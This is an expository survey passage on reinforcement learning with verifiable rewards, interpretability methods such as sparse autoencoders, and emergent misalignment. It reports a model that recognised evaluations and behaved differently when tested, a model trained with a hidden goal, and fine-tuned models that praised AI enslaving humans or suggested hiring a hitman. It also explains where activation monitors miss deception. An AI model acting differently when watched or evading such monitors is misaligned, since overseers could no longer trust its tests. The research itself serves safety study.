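Developers do not have worked solutions for every problem, so they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage of post-training in which software checks the model's answers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets a weight called its advantage:

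advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and only one of eight answers in a group is correct. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% chance of success per try gets all eight wrong 85% of the time.

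Researchers disagree about whether this process teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more frequent. To find out, they often use the pass-at-k test, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per try | Within 16 tries | Within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
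| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 12.5% | 88% | almost 100% |

If reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 2% to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem given enough tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

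Training can have this effect by concentrating success on fewer problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems in one try, and the trained model has a 90% chance on seven and none on the other three. The average success rate on one try rises from 2% to 63%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 70%. Yue and colleagues saw milder versions of this in their training runs and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise success at every number of tries.

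### Lucky guesses and narrowing

A high pass@256 score doesn't always show that a model can reason its way to an answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser has a 0.1% chance of being right on each try and a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only problems that a model solves on some minimum share of its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. However, another language model judged the reasoning, and only some of its judgments were checked by hand.

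Guessing probably explains only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but question what the fall means. Once a model solves a problem in one try out of eight, pass@256 for that problem is almost 100%, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiments, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised single-try success on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training the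 model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These updates can only make failed answers less probable, which leaves more probability for others. GRPO gives no training signal when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first giving the model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, then applying reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised pass@256 to an average of 9.8 points above the base models'. But the method includes some distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found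 could add new abilities.

### Old skills in new combinations

Experiments on commercial-style models can't settle the question because nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data, so several teams have built artificial tasks. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could apply individual functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply combinations of functions that were not in its training data, including some longer than any that were, while next-token training on the same data did not.

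How much reinforcement learning helps depends heavily on what the model can already do. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that accuracy on chains of four functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. After a supervised warm-up had brought accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, did raise pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations, including some with 15 to 20. This helps reconcile the earlier results, since standard tests of mathematics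 and code resemble material that models have already seen in pretraining.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task in which they could check every step. The model rewrites a string of letters according to fixed rules until one letter remains. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The harder problems take too many steps to write out in 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, which puts its average chance of success below about 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 tries, using mostly valid shortcuts that had never appeared in pretraining.

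They also trained a model to imitate its own successful answers. It found shortcuts too, but many broke the rules, because the model copied every step of any answer that happened to end correctly. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures. In a similar test with the language model Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning produced valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, including a kind that the model had not needed in training. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never produces. However, the token limit made the problems hard, and the base model might have solved some of them without shortcuts if the limit had been higher.

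Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, were more sceptical. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They saw no new methods appear after reinforcement learning on longer problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% with only the forward method and 50% with only the backward one, but a model that knew both learned when to use each and reached at least 95%.

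The disagreement is partly about terminology. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count better chaining of known steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine known steps into procedures that were out of reach in practice, if the base model succeeds often enough for training to begin. None of them shows reinforcement learning teaching a model something when pretraining had supplied none of the components.

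### When the model makes its own training data

Most of the theory in the previous sections assumes a fixed source of data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so each update also changes the data for the next one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a single number z sets the probability p of the correct answer, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training directly on the correct answer raises z at a rate of 1 − p. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is p, so z rises at a rate of only p(1 − p). In the same units of time, p reaches 50% after:

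| Starting p | Training on the correct answer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

If a model starts with one-twentieth the chance of answering correctly, training takes less than twice as long with a worked answer, but about 18 times as long with reinforcement learning.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for simplified language models. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of checked answers needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. To go beyond what the base model can already produce, training may need a number that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step answer right half the time will produce a fully correct answer about once in a million tries. If a checker could mark every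 step, the model would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that rewarding individual steps can avoid the exponential growth, but this requires a reliable way to check partial answers.

These results cover idealised models or a single answer. In a real run, a model uses the same weights for thousands of problems, so learning one can make another easier or harder. AISI lists as an open question whether theories of ordinary training can be extended to data that change as the model improves. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises the question of when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adapts PAC-Bayes bounds to this kind of training. Such a bound can limit how far a trained model's average reward falls on new problems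 from the same source, but developers cannot use it to predict which strategies a model will learn or whether any will be unintended.

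## What counts as a feature inside a network

Developers cannot predict which strategies a model will learn, so some researchers look for those strategies in the trained model. At every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, which anyone who has the weights can record. To monitor activations for signs that a model is about to deceive a user, for example, researchers have to know which patterns correspond to deception. They call such patterns features but have no agreed definition of the term. Simon and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability relies instead on four working assumptions, and hope a theory of training will show when each one holds.

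### Four working assumptions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are often poor candidates for features. Under the first assumption, linear representation, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, which usually combines many neurons. If h is a layer's activations and φ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the dot product φ · h measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a positive multiple of φ to h should make the model behave as if the feature were stronger.

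This works for many concepts. Linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, can detect a wide range of them. In each of 13 open chat models, Andy Arditi and collaborators (2024) found a direction that, when removed, largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. But Joshua Engels and collaborators showed the same year that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the direction that points to Monday gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, so a monitor needs a second direction to tell them apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Even where a concept is represented linearly, a probe may pick up information that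 the model stores but never uses.

The second assumption is locality, which means that features and circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) sit in particular parts of the network. In 2022 Kevin Wang and collaborators traced one skill in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. The skill is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes backup heads that contribute more when researchers disable the important ones. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that that head plays no part. Someone who disables a harmful mechanism also has to check that the behaviour has stopped.

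The third assumption, sparsity, is that each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. This is plausible because most text has nothing to do with giraffes or French law. But Xiaoqing Sun and collaborators found in 2025 that some features are active on a large share of tokens and serve a purpose, such as tracking position in the text. A monitor built to find rare signals could miss a disposition that is always present.

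The last assumption, compositionality, is that networks build complex computations from simpler parts. For example, the induction head from the previous section needs two attention heads in different layers. Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick found in 2023 that networks often solve the parts of a task in separate subnetworks, and that removing one can leave the others working. Arithmetic in larger models looks messier. Yaniv Nikankin and collaborators reported in 2024 that Llama 3 8B adds and subtracts using many rough rules, such as neurons that respond when the answer falls in a certain range. These rules are simple parts, but none of them corresponds to addition as a whole, and there may likewise be no single part that corresponds to deception.

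### Three features in two dimensions

If features are directions, a layer with d dimensions has room for only d of them at right angles. The superposition hypothesis, which came up earlier as a possible explanation of scaling laws, is that networks fit in many more by letting the directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

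φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−½, √3/2), φ₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. The readings φ · h are then:

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | How often |
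|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.7% |
| Only 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.24% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125% |

When only one feature is present, the network can recover it exactly by setting negative readings to zero, as many neurons do. Two or more features are present in only about 0.7% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), so the scheme usually works. If each feature were present half the time, the figure would be 50%, and the network would do better to drop one feature. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and collaborators at Anthropic trained tiny networks that packed in extra features when features were rare and kept only the most important ones when features were common.

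The 0.7% figure is too optimistic for someone monitoring feature 1. When that feature is present, at least one of the others is also present 9.75% of the time, and the reading then drops to 0.5 or 0. An alarm set to go off above 0.6 would miss almost a tenth of the cases it was meant to catch. It would miss more if the features tended to occur together, as related ideas do in text.

Real models have much more room. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016, so a layer could hold a huge number of features with little interference between any two. But the errors add up, and with 100 other features present at full strength, the typical error in a reading is about 0.16.

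Superposition would explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, but other explanations are possible. Victor Lecomte and collaborators showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when the network has at least as many neurons as features. Barez and colleagues therefore describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in superposition, a researcher has to recover a long list of directions from a short list of activations. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

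z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the first term measures the error in rebuilding h and the second penalises the use of many features. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If one feature has a true strength of 1, the best z minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Newer TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries. Researchers then look at the text on which each feature is most active and write a description of it, or have a language model do so.

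By 2024 OpenAI had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of the features made sense to people. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify safety properties, for example that the model would never lie. The list would have to be complete, and each feature would have to activate whenever it applied. Features often fail to do so because of absorption. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may stay off for the word "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss such cases.

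### Features that change with the random seed

If SAEs found the features that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. An early check in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that training was robust across two random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) got a different result with newer and larger SAEs. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For the smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as the SAEs grew, and many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses meaningful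 features. Paulo and Belrose call the result of a run a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging account of the same problem. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, although GPT-2 is a small model and their matching rule was looser. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features did much more damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to have shallow descriptions, such as a particular string of letters.

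The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Similarly, one surveyor could map a field by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west, and both could describe every point in it. This suggests that a monitor should watch a whole region, or use features that recur across many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from such recurring features with little or no loss of accuracy. Rare features remain a concern, because the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and deception may well be rare in the text that researchers use to train SAEs.

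These rates are weak evidence for the sparsity assumption, because the SAEs could use only 64 of their 16,384 features at a time, which caps the average rate at 0.39%. A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which SAEs produced features with plausible descriptions even when trained on transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

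### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

A tool can be useful without finding the true features, so researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests probes built from SAE features against ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had expected SAE probes to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs also gave poor results when used to make models forget dangerous knowledge, though the team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

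The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, is more mixed. Zhengxuan Wu and collaborators found in 2025 that simple baselines, including asking for the behaviour in the prompt, beat SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and other researchers had argued that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 result that may be more relevant to monitoring. AI agents had to predict how a model would behave in different circumstances, and tools for reading activations gave them no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

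### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Better tools would not help if the question has more than one right answer. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. Their main example was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is true. One way to compute it is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check that only the first is true. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The two methods always give the same answer, but a monitor searching for a neuron that computes "A and B" would find one only in a network that used the first method.

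Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. A match had to pass a causal test, in which changing the neurons had exactly the effect that changing the algorithm's variables would have. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

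The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. The problem shrank when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn a vast number of tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds a similar problem in pretrained language models from three families. More than one group of neurons can account for an answer, and this happens more often when the model is uncertain.

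Networks that behave identically can also work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether they had seen an odd number of 1s. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A new version of a model may therefore pass the same behavioural tests as the version researchers studied, yet work differently.

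The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the researcher's own choices. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the evidence for particular circuits does not hold across them. The circuits in this study were not interchangeable, whereas earlier work had found circuits that looked different but carried out the same computation, which would make the variation harmless. A company could therefore give a regulator an honest explanation of its model, and an equally careful auditor could arrive at a different one.

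Méloux and colleagues are open to the idea that this may not matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If a monitor only has to predict behaviour or change it, any explanation that lets it do so is good enough. But two explanations can make the same predictions for every input researchers have tried and different predictions for the next one.

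### Whether different models converge

Monitoring would be easier if all capable models represented the world the same way, because researchers could then study one model and apply the results to the next. Minyoung Huh and collaborators proposed in 2024 that models are converging on such a shared representation, which they called Platonic. They found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representations resemble those of vision models.

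*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities among n items in one model with those in another. For two unrelated sets of random activations with d dimensions, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is about 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000, so wider models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Depth also raises the score, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to choose from, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

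To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared on measures that compare the whole space. It remained on measures of whether items have the same nearest neighbours in both models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

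*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure was local and ignored distances, while the others were global and depended on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. The measure links all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that both models share. Larger models agreed more by this measure too, even after the correction for chance. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened. Models thus seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on the distances between them.

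This means that a monitor built for one model may not work on another. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and both depend on geometry. Two models could both group lies with other lies, and a probe trained on the first could still fail on the second. These studies compared vision models with language models. Successive versions of one company's model may be more alike, but a developer would still need to retest the probe on each version.

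### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems. The ambitious camp still aims to understand networks fully. According to Barez and colleagues, its members argue that only a full understanding could rule out hidden failures or deception. Leo Gao defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. Some of this progress comes from training models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace. Gao acknowledges that current tools fall far short, and a detailed analysis of a leading model would be extremely expensive.

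The pragmatic camp includes Google DeepMind's team, which in 2025 gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its leader, Neel Nanda, recommends working on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble the ones researchers expect to face later. The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to define a feature or fully explain how the model recognised tests.

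In another proxy task, in 2025, Samuel Marks and collaborators at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send it prompts failed. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the success came from the weights and how much from the data. It is also unclear whether a planted goal resembles one that develops by itself.

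Pragmatism is easiest to justify when someone can check the answer. A developer can measure how often a probe catches known examples of a behaviour, whether or not the probe corresponds to a true feature. But pragmatic tools still depend on assumptions that theory has not settled. Subtracting a direction works only if the model represents the property at least roughly as a direction, and a probe that catches every known example may miss a new kind. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* accepts this limit and argues that superposition and errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions from a model's internals. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, because an imperfect monitor can be worth having if other safeguards catch some of the missed cases.

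## Why behaviour outside the training conditions is hard to predict

Developers test a model on inputs they have thought of, but users give it others. The guarantees for generalisation to similar data do not cover these, because they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Outside that source, a model's behaviour depends on which solution training happened to reach, and test scores may reveal little about that.

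### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data underspecify a model if many solutions fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The earlier model with two weights had one training example, which required 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Suppose every input in the training and test data is a multiple of (2, 1). The weights (2, 1) and (2.5, 0) then give the same answers, so their test scores are identical. But on the input (0, 1), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

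Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed in 2019 how large such differences can be. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and collaborators at Google found similar spreads in image recognition and medical prediction, and their paper popularised the term "underspecification".

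Each of those models did one job, and the researchers knew which unusual inputs to try. A general-purpose assistant is harder to check, because fine-tuning it on one subject can change how it behaves on all the others.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example was found by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. But it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user try the expired drugs in the medicine cabinet, and told someone who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. The team first reported this in February 2025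 and called it emergent misalignment.

The researchers measured the effect by having another model score each answer for harm and coherence, and they excluded incoherent answers. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original experiment found a rate of only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

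Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model: one on secure code, one on examples of complying with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class on security. None became misaligned in the same broad way, so the team suggested that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than their content. Nadaf got a different result for the last control on a model with 14 billion parameters, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

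Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction from the data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on them, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. Edward Turner and collaborators found misalignment rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sporting advice.

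*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the effect in models trained on wrong answers about health, law, cars and several other subjects. It also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and in models that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model too, so safety training cannot be the sole cause. Newer models may be less prone to it. In a comparison of eight open-weight models, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the two most recent changed least overall, although deception increased in all eight.

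Most of these datasets came from language models, and the evidence on human writing is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human errors only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can erode what a model learned in earlier safety training.

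### Rival explanations

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning may change which kind it imitates. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful author as 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one, and the malicious author is twice as likely to write each piece of unexplained insecure code. After ten examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the two authors are about equally probable. If the user asked for insecure code, a helpful author would write it too, so the examples wouldn't change the odds, which would explain the result of the educational control.

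Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they named the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

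Nadaf ran the most direct test. He took a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data and gave it the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. He derived a small set of persona directions from the differences in the model's activations. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the experiment does not show that one can prevent the broad misalignment while still teaching the model that advice.

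*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether the persona explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes testing this by training on harmful data while preserving the model's imitations of other characters, then checking whether the assistant still turns bad.

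A model could also learn to give bad advice on one subject only, and the persona account does not fully explain why it doesn't. Anna Soligo and collaborators argued in 2026 that this narrow solution exists, but that training reaches the broad one first because it is more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the chemistry experiment, varied the learning-rate schedule when training on risky financial advice and found no run that fitted the data as well with less broad misalignment. This only weakly supports Soligo's argument, because they tried one model and one dataset, and finding a narrow solution might need a different kind of search.

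Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 prompts lay from the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Presenting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the rate of misalignment. Removing a single activation direction also did not reduce misalignment in every model. In a model trained on medical advice, removing a direction found with insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

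Averaging over groups of up to 20 prompts, and using the layer where the relationship was strongest, makes these correlations look stronger than they would for single prompts. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a random token to a prompt, which could change the answers a lot. Distance helps to forecast where fine-tuning will have the most effect, but it does not explain why training on insecure code leads to contempt for humans rather than to some other change, such as careless spelling.

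The newest explanation is that misalignment comes from training a model to state what it does not believe. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. For mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. They then taught copies of the model 12 false facts about current events, one per copy. Every copy asserted its false fact, but some still represented the true one, according to a probe for truthfulness, and these copies were the most misaligned. Embedding the false fact in a coherent story caused less misalignment in 11 of the 12 cases. This could matter for routine updates, because a true but new fact may also contradict what a model learned before, and because a standard content filter flagged at most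 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset.

These results do not rule out the persona account, because someone who keeps saying things they know are false is dishonest, and the models' activations did shift towards dishonesty. The results also conflict somewhat with the OpenAI experiments, where subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues counted absurd answers as incoherent, and obvious errors produced more of them. The explanations are mostly compatible. Personas could explain why a broad change is possible, ease of learning could explain why training tends to produce it, and distance could explain where it shows most. But nobody has combined them into a method for predicting whether a new dataset will cause misalignment, and how much.

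Narrow training can also improve behaviour. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity, made a model safer across many other kinds. Fixes for misalignment are less dependable than they first seemed. Wang and colleagues removed the measured misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that misalignment can survive further training on good examples in contexts that resemble the original data. It also survived in such contexts when researchers diluted the bad data with good data, or told the model during training that they wanted the bad behaviour.

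### Subliminal learning

Filtering the training data for harmful content would not catch everything. In 2025 Alex Cloud and collaborators described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
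2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

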